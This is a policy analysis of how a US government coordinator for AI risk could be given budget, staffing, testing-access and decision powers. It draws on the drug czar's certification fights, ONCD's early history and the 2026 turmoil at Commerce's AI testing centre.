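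On 6 November he told William Cohen, the defense secretary, that he could not certify the budget. Cohen called the request "excessive" and argued that the Pentagon would struggle to spend more in Mexico than it already planned, and that it could not expand its Andean work until Congress granted new legal authority. Cohen did not comply, despite the requirement that he "shall comply", and GAO's account mentions no penalty.

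McCaffrey had also given his letter to the Washington Post, along with an interview in which he said that the Pentagon "just blew it off". An official in his office, quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Drug Czar Attacks Pentagon's Effort in Fight*, said, "We're doing this to make a point". The White House was displeased, and its spokesman said that OMB would resolve the matter quietly and patiently, and "not in The Washington Post", according to Government Executive's *DoD, Drug Czar in Budget Spat* (1997).

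McCaffrey then appealed to OMB for the full $141 million. In mid-December the Pentagon announced support for more drug control money, and the president's budget included $883 million. About $75 million of this was new money for three of McCaffrey's four programmes, a little over half of what he had requested. The Pentagon agreed to redirect $15 million in expected savings to the fourth. Congress later raised the total to $937 million, close to the $950 million he had wanted.

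The executive branch's part of the increase is good evidence of McCaffrey's influence, because the draft, his objection and the final figure are all on record and the new money went to programmes he had named. It isn't conclusive, because the Pentagon had said in September that it might add drug-control money once it settled its overall budget with OMB. The increase from Congress is much weaker evidence that certification had an effect. In the same emergency law, Congress gave the Customs Service, whose budget McCaffrey had certified as adequate, an extra $267 million, over six times what it gave the Pentagon for drug control.

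A threat to refuse certification can also work. In October 1997 McCaffrey's staff drafted a letter to reject the budget of the health department's agency for drug treatment and mental health and to request at least $450 million more, most of it for treatment. After two meetings, the department added about $192 million to a request it had already sent to OMB, a step that officials at the treatment agency described as unusual. McCaffrey then certified the budget.

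Certification had led the department to add money for treatment, but it could not bind OMB, which undid much of the gain. OMB kept the added money but cut other parts of the agency's budget. The president requested $1.36 billion for the agency's drug programmes, less than the $1.44 billion the department had offered before McCaffrey's staff drafted their letter.

McCaffrey certified thirteen of the fourteen budgets he reviewed, three of them before the agencies had formally submitted complete figures. He called the State Department's budget only "minimally" adequate because State sought more money for the Andes but none for Mexico or the Caribbean. In internal memos, his office described the decision as a collective opinion, not a technical analysis. This flexibility let the office choose which budgets to contest, but it also made the decision easier for a secretary to dispute.

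In 2011 ONDCP officials told GAO that the office had refused to certify only one budget, the Pentagon's for 1999. Nobody seems to have published a later count. The officials said the power gave them valuable leverage in negotiations, and the health department's retreat supports that claim. But five of the six agencies GAO questioned that year said the drug czar's guidance was only one influence on their priorities, in most cases because OMB or their own departments made the decisions.

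The power also depends on someone using it. The office had no Senate-confirmed director for almost all of 2017 and 2018, and Sacco and Finklea noted that it issued no drug strategy in either year. Without a current strategy, a certifier has little basis for judging whether a budget is adequate.

### Money that Congress has already voted

On paper, the drug czar's powers over money Congress has already appropriated go further than certification. The 1998 version of the law required agencies to get his approval before asking Congress to let them move more than $5 million of drug-control money to a different use. He could transfer up to 3% of an agency's drug-control money to another agency, but only if both agency heads agreed. He could also issue a "fund control notice", which an ONDCP circular describes as a limit on spending all or part of an agency's drug-control money.

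By 1999 the office had never made a transfer or issued a notice, and its officials could not recall rejecting an agency's request to move money. They said a transfer could damage their relations with the agencies. The requirement for consent also made the transfer power nearly redundant, since two agencies that agree to move money have little need for a drug czar to order it.

GAO thought that the mere existence of fund control notices made the office's requests more persuasive, but agencies may learn to discount a threat that nobody carries out. The right to approve changes looks more useful because the agency must seek the drug czar's approval. He can withhold a signature without starting a public fight, and the agency has a reason to consult him before it makes plans. Agencies did normally discuss their requests for approval with the office in advance.

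### The director of national intelligence

The director of national intelligence has the strongest budget powers of any of these coordinators. Congress created the post in 2004 by amending the *National Security Act of 1947*. The director gives the intelligence agencies guidance, then determines one combined budget for them and presents it to the president. If an agency cuts something the director wants, the director can put it back in the request. After Congress votes, OMB releases the money as the director instructs.

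The director can also move money from one intelligence agency to another to fund a higher priority, with OMB's approval. The agency losing the money doesn't have to agree as long as it loses less than $150 million and less than 5% of its intelligence funds in a year. Richard Clarke had no such power over the CIA's counterterrorism money in the 1990s.

These powers cover only the National Intelligence Program, which excludes intelligence that the armed forces collect solely for tactical operations. Most of the large intelligence agencies are part of the Defense Department, and the 2004 law required the president to protect the authority of department heads. A director who takes money from an agency such as NSA may still have to deal with an angry defense secretary.

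For AI, the main problem is defining which spending the programme covers. Jay Clayton, who chairs the Super Intelligence Force, has these budget powers because he is the director of national intelligence. They give him a strong say over NSA's intelligence work on AI models but none over the budget of CAISSI, Commerce's testing centre, because it isn't part of the intelligence community. An AI coordinator with equivalent powers would need a law that defines an AI risk budget across civilian and military agencies.

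Defining which spending counts as AI risk would be difficult. The drug budget covered 39 departments, agencies and programmes in 2011, and officials argued over which costs belonged in it. The Pentagon's share included part of the cost of running ships and aircraft that also did other work. Similarly, an engineer at Commerce may test both how well a model writes software and whether it can attack a power station. If departments decide how much of her salary counts as AI risk, they can appear to meet the strategy by counting a larger share of it, without hiring anyone.

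### An invented dispute over $25 million

An example with invented figures shows how much these powers differ. Suppose the government's AI risk strategy calls for $500 million in fiscal year 2029. CISA is to request $150 million, NSA $140 million, Energy $100 million, Commerce $60 million and the Treasury $50 million. Four of them request their full share, but the secretary of commerce asks for only $35 million because he wants the other $25 million for a different programme. The coordinator thinks this will leave CAISI unable to test several new models.

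| Power | What the coordinator does | What Commerce has for AI risk |
|---|---|---|
| Comment | Tells the secretary that the request doesn't fit the strategy | $35 million requested |
| Joint memo with OMB | Persuades the examiner to move $10 million from another Commerce programme | $45 million requested |
| Certification | Refuses to certify, names $60 million as adequate and appeals to OMB | About $48 million requested |
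| Transfer with consent | Asks the other four agencies for 3% of their AI risk money | At most $48.2 million to spend |
| Transfer without consent | Takes just under 5% from each of the other four | Just under $57 million to spend |
| Setting the request | Writes the full amount into a combined budget | $60 million requested |

The certification figure assumes that the coordinator wins about 53% of the gap, the share McCaffrey won from the Pentagon in the president's budget. One case is weak evidence for a forecast, and a coordinator with less support could win nothing. OMB could also approve the $48 million and then take $13 million from another part of CAISSI's work, much as it cut the treatment agency.

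Both transfers assume that Congress has voted $35 million for Commerce and the full amounts for the others, a total of $440 million. With consent, the coordinator can collect at most 3% of this, or $13.2 million. NSA would have to give up $4.2 million so that Commerce could test models that NSA believes it should test itself, and it would probably refuse. If consent were not required, the coordinator could raise almost $22 million, but some of it would come from CISA's work to protect utilities. A fund control notice could stop Commerce from spending part of its $35 million on something else, but could not increase that amount.

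Only a coordinator with the power to set the request can put the full $60 million in the budget that OMB and the president consider, and they or Congress could still cut it. The coordinator may also be wrong about the amount. If NSA already tests the same models, the secretary's $35 million may be enough, and a coordinator with that power would make the government pay for the same tests twice.

### Whether a small office can win

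Critics of budget vetoes argue that vetoes start fights a small office will lose. The Office of National Drug Control Policy (ONDCP 2026) requested 72 full-time posts and $21.8 million for 2027, so it is far smaller than the departments whose budgets it reviews. A cabinet secretary can appeal to the president, call allies in Congress and wait for the coordinator to leave. If a coordinator refuses to certify a budget and gets nothing in return, every other agency learns that it can ignore the coordinator too.

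The one refusal on record doesn't fit this prediction, since McCaffrey challenged the largest department and got more than half of what he wanted. But he had advantages that an AI coordinator might lack. He was a retired general who knew the Pentagon well, and drug czars sat in the cabinet from 1993 to 2009. Clinton had also publicly supported him on funding. In a speech published by The American Presidency Project, Clinton told him, as his "first act of duty", to plan the transfer of $250 million from the Pentagon's 1996 budget to drug control. Cohen could not assume that the president would back him against McCaffrey.

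The $141 million McCaffrey wanted was also small by the Pentagon's standards. It was less than a tenth of 1% of a defence budget of about $250 billion, so Cohen had less to lose by giving in than by having a long dispute with a colleague whom Congress liked. Much of the money for AI risk is similarly small. An AI coordinator who wanted to double CAISI's $10 million budget would be asking for a sum that Commerce or OMB could easily spare.

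Certification has another weakness that more staff or a better-known director would not fix. The coordinator judges only whether an agency is requesting enough, and so always argues for more spending. Three of the six agencies GAO questioned in 2011 said it was difficult to satisfy different offices around the president, such as a drug czar who pressed for more drug money and an OMB that wanted restraint. Some officials also doubted that the drug czar's office was neutral, since it ran drug programmes of its own. OMB would take an AI coordinator more seriously if the coordinator could also say that a request was too high, or that two agencies were requesting money for the same work.

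A better design for AI might replace the veto with a requirement that agencies and OMB respond to the coordinator's objections. Any agency that requests less than its share under the strategy would have to attach the coordinator's written objection and its own reply to its budget request. The OMB director would then have to hear both sides before passback, and could send the dispute to the president if they still disagreed. The coordinator would lose some of these disputes, but in private and only after OMB had considered how the cut would affect the strategy. OMB would reasonably worry that other coordinators would demand the same right. Congress could limit the coordinator to a few objections a year, so that the coordinator would save them for cuts that mattered.

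## Staff, expertise and access to test results

Most of a coordinator's powers depend on staff. For example, a right to see drafts is useless if nobody has time to read them, and a written objection to Commerce's budget will persuade OMB only if someone on the coordinator's staff knows what it costs to test an AI model.

### What the staff do

Much of the work is keeping track of other people's work. Checking on one of the 69 initiatives in ONCD's plan for the 2023 cyber strategy means phoning the agency, reading what it sends and writing a note. If that takes a day a month for each initiative, the checks alone take 69 days of work a month, or more than three full-time jobs, not counting any work to deal with late initiatives.

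Staff also write the first drafts of decision papers, which lets them choose the options that go in. Busy agencies will often correct someone else's draft rather than write their own. In the grid case, a coordinator whose staff have a draft warning ready on the ninth day can make NSA object to particular sentences instead of the whole idea.

The coordinator needs staff with the technical skill to check agencies' claims. When the NSA argues that a warning would show attackers where to look, for example, someone has to read the test results and judge which details an attacker could use. Without such a person, the coordinator can only propose a compromise or side with the agency they trust more.

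Finally, staff follow up on agencies' commitments, which works only if the commitments are specific. According to Matishak, the cyber strategy that Cairncross's office produced in March 2026 was seven pages long and included a pledge to "detect, confront, and defeat cyber adversaries". That pledge gives no agency a specific task or deadline that staff could check, though the administration may have put the details in an unpublished plan.

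A small staff can also anticipate developments. Salvador, Crovitz and Mahmood argue in *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* that a few informed analysts could have predicted AI's growing demand for energy years in advance, but that the government lacked the staff, mandate and technical capacity. This is easier to say in hindsight, since the same analysts would probably have predicted some things that never happened. Still, agencies with programmes to run seldom have people to spare for forecasting.

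### Permanent staff and detailees

A coordinator can hire staff directly or borrow detailees from the agencies. New offices tend to borrow because the home agency usually keeps paying the salary. Clarke and Kristine Gebbie, the AIDS czar, both relied on detailees.

If the coordinator asks to borrow an agency's best AI engineer, the agency will probably offer someone it can more easily spare, and it may want that person back in a crisis. Some agencies also have fewer people to lend than they used to. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute in New York, notes that the Trump administration cut CISA's staff by a third and forced out nearly all of its senior career officials. Meanwhile, the June 2026 executive order gave CISA new AI duties without specifying who would do the work.

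Staff on loan may also hesitate to criticize the agency they will return to. Suppose an NSA analyst on loan to the coordinator concludes that NSA is exaggerating the danger of warning the utilities. In a year she will go back to NSA, where managers who remember the dispute will decide whether to promote her. She may stay honest and still express her doubts more gently than she otherwise would. But she also knows how NSA classifies evidence and whom to phone there, which an outsider might need a year to learn.

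Staff on loan to the White House commonly stay a year or two, so an office that relies on them must keep training replacements. Employees on the office's own payroll can stay longer, although many White House staff are political appointees who leave with the president or sooner.

An office staffed largely by detailees can still be powerful. Agencies have traditionally supplied most of the NSC's policy staff, who have often been the most powerful coordinators in the government. Good people want to go there because a posting can help their careers. Nobody seems to have measured whether offices with more permanent staff get more cooperation from agencies. For AI, it would make sense to hire the few people who judge agencies' technical claims and to borrow those who mainly deal with their home agency.

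### ONCD's slow start

The law that created ONCD in January 2021 allowed for up to 75 staff but provided no money. When Chris Inglis became director that summer, the White House gave the office $250,000 from a contingency fund. In November Congress voted it $21 million, which comes to $280,000 for each of 75 staff, including overheads, so the contingency money would not have covered one post at that rate.

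Congress did not give the director specific authority to accept detailees until December 2021, so ONCD could not easily borrow people to make up for the shortage. ONCD had about 55 employees by August 2022, according to GAO, and the office thought it might reach 75 by the end of September. One of Inglis's main appointments was a deputy who also worked at OMB as the government's chief information security officer. Inglis wanted him for his knowledge of budgets and cybersecurity, but the arrangement also gave ONCD a colleague inside OMB, which decides what agencies may request in their budgets.

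By 2026 the office had 85 posts. Trump's budget request would keep all of them but cut the office's funding by $3 million, according to Frazier. At $280,000 a post, the cut equals the cost of almost eleven posts. The office could leave jobs vacant, spend less on contractors or pay its staff less, but lower pay would make it even harder to compete with AI companies for engineers.

ONCD was also losing people who would be hard to replace. In May 2026, Nextgov/FCW's *Top White House cyber policy official to soon depart* reported that Alexandra Seymour, a senior official on ONCD's policy team, was about to leave. She had run the staff of a House cybersecurity subcommittee and advised a Senate committee on AI. A lobbyist for community banks credited her with getting industry's views into national cyber policy. In June, Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* reported that Thomas Lind,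 Cairncross's head of policy, also planned to leave, which would further deplete the administration's technical expertise. Sriram Krishnan, a main author of Trump's AI policy, was preparing to go as well.

Seymour and Lind were only two people in an office of 85, but they held senior policy jobs and left while ONCD was trying to take the lead on AI. Neither article gives their reasons for leaving. They may have had better offers, or seen that decisions on AI were being made elsewhere.

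### Does a director need a technical background?

Frazier recounts that by the spring of 2026, some officials and people in the industry doubted that Cairncross, who had no technical background, had the expertise to lead on AI. White House officials gave much the same reason for his removal that November, according to *Trump replaces cyber chief after week of Tech Chaos* (Hanson, 2026).

Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, had expressed a different view in May. Federal News Network's *WH ‘studying’ AI security executive order* quoted him as saying he was "highly confident" in Cairncross's work coordinating the response to Mythos, an Anthropic model that can quickly find and exploit software flaws. Officials rarely criticise a colleague on television, so the remark is weak evidence that Hassett was satisfied.

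Scott Bessent, the official who gained the most as Cairncross lost influence, was not an engineer either. He managed a hedge fund before he became treasury secretary, and he does not directly oversee AI testing. Yet Amazon went to him with its concerns about the safety of Anthropic's models. One person told Axios that companies trust him as "a sober actor". Susie Wiles, then the White House chief of staff, also listened to him. His example suggests that standing with the president's aides and with industry can matter more than technical knowledge, which did not protect Rob Joyce's job in 2018.

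Bessent and his allies complained that Cairncross lacked urgency. A lack of technical knowledge may have been one cause, because an official who can't judge a technical claim may wait for someone else to judge it. But Cairncross may also have been slow on purpose. Some security experts thought the alarm over Mythos was premature, and a director with an engineering degree might have agreed with them.

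Frazier recommends giving the office enough money to recruit experts who can fill the director's technical gaps. This works if the director listens to them and can tell when they disagree about something important. Congress could also require either the director or the deputy to have worked on AI or computer security. A president could then choose a director for his standing in Washington, because the deputy would have the technical experience. A technical director with a politically experienced deputy could work too, but Vaughn's account of Jerome Jaffe, the drug expert who struggled as a manager, shows how much would depend on the deputy.

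### The companies know most

A drug czar can commission surveys of drug use, and a cyber director can ask the NSA what foreign hackers are doing. But most of the evidence about the risks of advanced AI comes from the few companies that train the models, run the first tests and decide who else gets access. These companies want to sell the models, so they have a reason to describe the results favourably.

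A coordinator who hears only from a developer can't easily tell whether it is careful or overconfident. Competitors may have relevant information, but they also have their own interests. Amazon, for example, is a major investor in Anthropic and also develops rival models. It may have been right to raise its concerns with Bessent, but he would have needed someone without a stake to check them.

A government testing body can run the same test on several companies' unreleased models, which the companies can't do themselves. It can also tell the coordinator how much confidence a result deserves. For example, a model that fails to break into a simulated power station may be harmless, or the testers may not have given it enough time or the right tools.

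### A centre with about 30 people

The main civilian testing body is CAISSI (formerly CAISI), at the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). A hearing paper from the House Science Committee (2026) calls it a hub for technical expertise that tests the most advanced American and foreign models. By May 2026 it had carried out 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. It also had agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, in addition to its earlier ones with OpenAI and Anthropic.

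It did this with about 30 staff, including Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher who used to work at OpenAI. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* describes the centre's technical talent as some of the strongest in Washington, but points out that nobody in the government or the companies has a legal duty to listen to it.

Congress set aside $10 million for the centre in its last appropriation, out of $55 million for NIST's AI research and $1.85 billion for NIST as a whole, according to *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), in which House members asked for full funding. The centre also has a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, spread over two years, which brings its 2026 funding to about $15 million.

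The loan probably explains why comparisons with Britain differ. Transformer puts the funding of the UK's AI Security Institute at almost six times CAISI's, while an Associated Press story carried by ABC News puts it at about eight times. Six times $15 million is $90 million and eight times $10 million is $80 million, so the two sources imply roughly the same British budget. The British institute also has more than three times as many staff as CAISI.

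Almost everyone who has proposed a figure for CAISI wants it to have more money.

| Source of the figure | Amount a year |
|---|---|
| Congress's last appropriation | $10 million |
| The same, with half of the loan | about $15 million |
| AI Security and Innovation Act, a House bill | $20 million |
| The administration's request for 2027 | $28 million |
| America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump | $50 million to $100 million |
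| Draft of the Great American AI Act | $100 million |
| Federation of American Scientists | up to $155 million |

According to a NIST budget presentation (2026), the 2027 request would raise CAISI's budget from its current $11 million while cutting NIST's laboratory programmes from about $844 million to $729 million. The Federation of American Scientists also proposes spending between $155 million and $275 million to set up an enlarged centre, partly for secure computing facilities.

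More money would pay for more tests, but officials can still ignore the results. In June 2026 the Commerce Department put export controls on Anthropic's models Mythos and Fable, and the company took them offline. CAISI seems to have tested one of the models only days earlier. Transformer found that CAISI's evaluations had little influence on the decision, even though CAISI's own department formally made it. The people who did influence it included Bessent, Wiles, David Sacks and several business leaders.

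There is also less public evidence of CAISI's work than of its British counterpart's. The safety documents that OpenAI and Anthropic published with some of their 2026 models credit the British institute with finding several vulnerabilities and CAISI with none. CAISI may have found flaws that the companies fixed without naming it, or that the government kept secret.

### Changes of director

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to run the centre. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that he was still onboarding when the department selected someone else. Transformer reports that the White House removed him four days into the job, in part because of its hostility to Anthropic. Fortune (2026) reported that unnamed administration officials complained that nobody had told them about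 the appointment. If so, the White House learned too late who would run the government's main AI testing centre, and a coordinator should prevent such surprises.

His replacement, Chris Fall, had directed the Energy Department's Office of Science and spent nearly four years as a vice president at MITRE, a research nonprofit. Fall left in July after three months. According to Johnson's *Director of Commerce AI standards office out after three months*, the department gave no reason, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became the centre's acting director while continuing to run NIST. In November the centre still had no permanent head.

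Each time CAISI changes director, a coordinator who relies on it has to get to know the new one, and so do the companies that share their unreleased models with it. Raman also has to run the rest of NIST, which leaves him less time to argue for CAISI's test findings in White House meetings.

### The halt to publication

In June 2026 Trump administration officials, including Cairncross, told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations while the government carried out the new executive order, according to Wall Street Journal reporting summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The centre could still test models and share results inside the government.

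The instruction came as officials grew more worried that people would use models such as Mythos for cyberattacks or to develop biological weapons. Some caution is reasonable, for the same reason that NSA resists a detailed warning in the grid case, but a public summary can describe what a model can do without describing how. The halt also seems to have lasted longer than its stated purpose required. The White House called its testing framework final on 3 August, but the centre was still not publishing three months later. Officials may think carrying out the order involves more than the framework, but they have not said so publicly.

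Ted Budd, a Republican senator, objected on 26 June in a letter asking the White House to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible" (Senator Budd's office, 2026). He argued that published findings help other researchers, and that CAISI's reports on the Chinese company DeepSeek had helped businesses avoid unsafe models. The halt therefore also deprived the administration of a credible way to criticise Chinese AI.

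### Which White House office?

On 8 November 2026 the Associated Press reported that CAISSI's officials had recently been asked to report informally to "an office of the White House". It cited two former government officials who did not want to be named, and it did not say which office.

The best clue came four weeks earlier, on 12 October, when Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by The Information, a technology news site, that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, who directs the Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), and Cairncross at ONCD. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, had reportedly invited both men to co-manage the centre about six months before.

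The office is therefore probably OSTP or ONCD. This fits with Cairncross having helped order the halt to publication in June, and with Budd having addressed his letter to Cairncross and Kratsios and only copied Lutnick. But the two news reports may describe different arrangements, since moving three people to the White House differs from asking a centre's officials to report there informally. The public evidence also doesn't show which of the two offices it was. Cairncross left later in November, so Kratsios is the only one of the two original supervisors still in his post.

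Neither office can offer CAISSI much money. OSTP's whole budget, according to a July budget paper from the House Science Committee (2026), is $8 million a year, which is less than CAISSI's own appropriation. The move could also weaken the centre, which had already lost its director. If it still has about 30 staff, three senior officials are a tenth of them.

### Close to the coordinator or at a distance

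The White House argues for the move on the grounds that the centre was too far from the decisions. An official told The Information that coordination problems with the Commerce Department had shown the need to bring CAISI's leaders closer. The export controls on Mythos and Fable support this argument, because CAISI had relevant results but little influence over the decision. In the grid case, a finding that has to pass through NIST's director and the commerce secretary might reach the coordinator after the tenth day. If the testers work in the same building, he can ask them that morning whether a particular sentence would help an attacker.

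The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* takes this argument much further. It proposes that the head of an enlarged centre should by law be the principal adviser on AI risks to the president and the NSC. The director could put threat assessments in the president's daily intelligence briefing and call emergency meetings of the Deputies or Principals Committee. The power to call those meetings would have helped Clarke in 2001. But the director would then both measure the danger and argue for a response. Once she had told the president that a model was too dangerous to release, she would have a personal reason to doubt any later test results to the contrary.

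People outside the White House are more likely to believe test results if the testers work at a distance from it. Critics of the new arrangement told the Associated Press that the White House might alter or mute CAISSI's findings to please the AI industry. An AI company might instead fear that the White House would skew findings against it. The Pentagon had already declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused it unrestricted use of its technology. If CAISSI now found one of Anthropic's models dangerous, the company and its supporters in Congress could ask whether the finding came from the tests or from the dispute. Nobody has shown that the White House changed a result, but outsiders can't check while the reports stay secret.

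Companies' trust is useful because they provide access voluntarily. A company that expects its test results to reach hostile officials the same day may hand over a model late or leave out its own worst findings. Doing so would risk angering officials who have already used export controls against one developer, so the company might cooperate out of fear instead. Testers may then get access to the model, but the company's engineers probably won't volunteer what worries them.

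Events in 2026 suggest that a testing body's formal place in government does not determine how close it is to leaders or how independent it is. CAISI was formally at a distance from the White House, yet White House officials stopped it from publishing. Britain's institute is fairly close to the government's leaders and still gets credit for its findings. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the prime minister's AI adviser. Neither body has regulatory powers. Transformer nonetheless describes the British institute as having more influence across government than CAISI, though some of that influence may come from a budget several times as large.

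If the reporting line is informal and a finding changes on its way to the president, a senator also won't know whether to question Raman, Lutnick or Kratsios, and each can blame another.

The coordinator needs to see test results quickly but doesn't need to supervise the people who produce them. Congress could require CAISSI to send its full results to the coordinator, NSA and CISA within a day of finishing a test, while leaving its staff and budget at Commerce. Congress could also require an unclassified summary within, say, sixty days. The coordinator could delay a summary or remove a passage that would help attackers, but would have to explain why in writing to the congressional intelligence committees. The coordinator would still have some room to hide an embarrassing result, because almost any finding about a dangerous model might help an attacker.

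Official statistics already work in a similar way. The Bureau of Labor Statistics gives the president's economic advisers the monthly jobs figures shortly before publishing them, but the advisers can't change the figures or hold them back. A president can still punish the bureau for bad news. In August 2025 Trump fired its commissioner hours after a weak jobs report, but by then the figures were public.

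## Decision rights and rival coordinators

A coordinator who has the Commerce Department's test results on the morning of the tenth day still needs a decision, and the government makes most security decisions in meetings. The official who calls the meeting, writes the agenda and records the outcome has an advantage over the other participants. Between 2021 and 2023, two White House officials had competing claims to run these meetings on cybersecurity, and the one with the much larger staff resigned.

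### From working group to cabinet

*Organization of the National Security Council and Subcommittees* (Trump, 2025) kept the committee levels that presidents have used since 1989 and set detailed rules for them. A matter usually starts in a policy coordination committee, where officials of roughly assistant secretary rank draft options under a chair from the NSC staff. Harder matters go up to the Deputies Committee and then to the Principals Committee.

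The principals' voting rules make it much easier to block a decision than to reach one. The principals can settle a matter without the president only if every voting member present supports the same option or abstains. A single formal objection sends the matter to the full NSC, which the president chairs. The principals also vote separately on whether the president needs to be involved, so any one of them can insist on it.

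If the dispute over warning the utilities reaches the principals, the secretary of defense, who would speak for NSA, has a vote. The secretary of homeland security, who would speak for CISA, is a member only when the NSC meets as the Homeland Security Council. At an ordinary meeting, the committee could therefore unanimously reject CISA's warning without the homeland security secretary having a vote. The secretary of commerce, whose department tests AI models, and the National Cyber Director are not members either, although the director of the nearly empty pandemic office has a seat by law. The national security adviser may invite the officials who are not members, but does not have to.

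The cyber director had a stronger formal position under Joe Biden. *How the National Cyber Director Position Is Going to Work* (Costello and Montgomery, 2021) explains that Biden's memorandum on the NSC gave the director a place on the Principals Committee. Trump's memorandum revoked Biden's, and the director then needed an invitation to attend.

### What each right would change

Four decision rights would each help a coordinator in the grid case.

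| Right | If the coordinator lacks it | If the coordinator has it |
|---|---|---|
| Chairing the meeting | The NSC staff choose the date and the guests | The coordinator calls a meeting for the ninth day and invites Commerce's testers |
| Clearing the document | CISA and Energy may send utilities different warnings | No warning goes out until the coordinator approves the text |
| Setting a deadline | NSA can study the draft for another week | NSA has until six o'clock, and silence counts as consent |
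| Sending a dispute up | The coordinator waits for a department to complain | The deputies see both versions that evening |

The right to chair is probably the most valuable, because a chair can usually set deadlines and decide when a dispute should go to the next level. The chair's side also writes the record. Trump's memorandum tells the NSC staff to present everyone's views "with accuracy and fidelity", but relies on the same staff to do so. A member who thinks the minutes of a Principals or Deputies Committee meeting are wrong normally has three business days to complain in writing, and can finally appeal to the White House chief of staff. By then, the agencies in the grid case may already have acted on the chair's version.

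A drawback of the right to clear documents is that a warning can stall in the coordinator's office as easily as at NSA. Deadlines also have a drawback, because they favour whichever agency already has its facts in order. In this case that is likely to be NSA, which ran the classified test.

### ONCD and its neighbours

When ONCD opened in 2021, three other offices were already doing parts of its job. The NSC's was the most powerful. Biden's advisers had planned his White House staff before Congress created ONCD, and they made Anne Neuberger, a senior NSA official, deputy national security adviser for cyber and emerging technology. She started in January 2021, six months before Chris Inglis. Eight people told Bloomberg that the administration was at first reluctant to appoint a cyber director because Congress seemed to be choosing the president's adviser for him.

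CISA, the second neighbour, helps victims of attacks and deals with companies every day. In the Foundation for Defense of Democracies' *Coaching the Cyber Team* (2025), Inglis said the director should be "the coach, not the quarterback", with CISA calling the plays on the field. ONCD was supposed to use its position in the White House to press other departments to follow CISA's advice, because CISA has trouble persuading them when their priorities differ.

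The third was OMB, where the federal chief information security officer oversees how civilian agencies protect their own networks. Inglis said people urged him to start his term by taking this official away from OMB. He chose not to fight OMB over this and instead gave the official, Chris DeRusha, a second title as his deputy. The arrangement let ONCD and OMB give the same instructions to more than 150 security officers across the government, and it let Inglis see how agencies were spending their money.

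The deal worked because both sides gained. No law had established DeRusha's position at OMB, so a title from a statutory office gave him some formal authority. Inglis had much less to offer Neuberger, whose colleagues on the NSC staff already ran the committees.

### Inglis and Neuberger

Inglis and Neuberger had worked together at NSA, and she had argued for his appointment. After he arrived, they met every week. But in October 2021 she held a virtual summit on ransomware with about 30 countries, and at first invited nobody from ONCD, CISA or the State Department. All three eventually got invitations as observers, Bloomberg Businessweek reported. According to John Costello, then Inglis's chief of staff, ONCD learned of another Neuberger meeting, on open-source software, from the companies she had invited. Neuberger and Inglis later disagreed about whether she had told him about it in person.

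Their worst conflict was over the national cyber strategy, which Inglis's office had spent months drafting. In an email that Bloomberg saw, Inglis wrote that three deputy secretaries had phoned him over one weekend in early December 2022. They told him that Neuberger was asking them to "repudiate" the strategy, although she had promised days earlier to support it at the deputies' meeting. Bloomberg could not corroborate this. Neuberger said she had only called the agencies in advance to learn their concerns, so that the meeting wouldn't get bogged down. In her view, the real disagreement was about how much of the text the agencies should see before it went to the president.

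Inglis left in February 2023, a few weeks before the White House published the strategy. He told some people that he had finished what he came to do, but five people familiar with his thinking said he left mainly because of his clashes with Neuberger.

Personality may explain part of this. Four people told Bloomberg that Neuberger and Jen Easterly, the head of CISA, also had a strained relationship and did not speak outside meetings and official functions. Cybersecurity Dive reported that Kemba Walden, who became acting director after Inglis, said she hadn't seen such tension, though as acting director she had little to gain by saying otherwise.

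But the design of the two posts made a conflict likely. When Costello and Montgomery described the new office in February 2021, they expected Neuberger's post to lead the writing of the cyber strategy, and the director to advise on the strategy and then carry it out. Inglis's office wrote it instead. Neuberger could reasonably see the strategy as part of her job, while Inglis could reasonably think that the author of a strategy should decide who sees the drafts.

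ONCD had about 80 employees by April 2023, and Neuberger's office had 14. ONCD's larger staff could produce a better draft but could not control how it reached the president. Neuberger wanted the agencies to meet first and, by her account, Inglis "ultimately agreed".

### Who led when attacks came

Neuberger led the White House response to three major attacks: the Russian intrusion through SolarWinds software, which came to light in December 2020, and the 2021 ransomware attacks on Colonial Pipeline and the meat producer JBS. All three began before Inglis took office, so they show only that Neuberger had established herself as the official in charge. A later case is more telling because ONCD was by then in operation. Early in the war in Ukraine, Biden urgently wanted state governors to prepare for Russian cyberattacks, and Neuberger's staff wrote the letter to them. Costello complained that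 nobody had told ONCD.

The written rules didn't settle who should lead. Barack Obama's 2016 directive on cyber incidents set up a Cyber Response Group of agencies to coordinate policy during an attack. *Annex to the Directive on United States Cyber Incident Coordination* (Obama, 2016) made the White House cybersecurity coordinator, "or an equivalent successor", the group's chair. After John Bolton abolished that post, both Neuberger and Inglis could claim to be the successor.

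Costello and Montgomery wrote that the ONCD law's drafters had wanted the president to update the directive and give the group to the director. But they described two officials as doing the same job. In a single item, they said that the director leads the actual response to major attacks and that he supports the deputy national security adviser, who coordinates the overall response. The NSC still ran the group in late 2024. Former officials quoted in Federal News Network's *Groups urge Trump to reinforce National Cyber Director role* proposed moving it to ONCD, and in October 2025 Ma and Montgomery were still asking for the directive to be rewritten.

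### The 2023 strategy as a test of convening

The strategy shows what ONCD could do by bringing agencies together. The White House published it on 2 March 2023, and in July ONCD released a plan that divided the strategy's 27 objectives into 69 initiatives. Eighteen agencies shared the work, according to The Stack. Each initiative had one responsible agency, a list of contributing agencies and a quarter in which it was due.

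According to GAO's *National Cyber Director Needs to Take Additional Actions* (2024), ONCD followed up through monthly meetings of the agencies' lead officials for the plan and monthly check-ins with each agency. It also gave everyone a list of contacts for each initiative. If two agencies disagreed, ONCD could take the matter to assistant secretaries and then to deputy secretaries. GAO had planned to criticise ONCD for not documenting how agencies would resolve conflicts, but dropped the criticism after seeing these arrangements.

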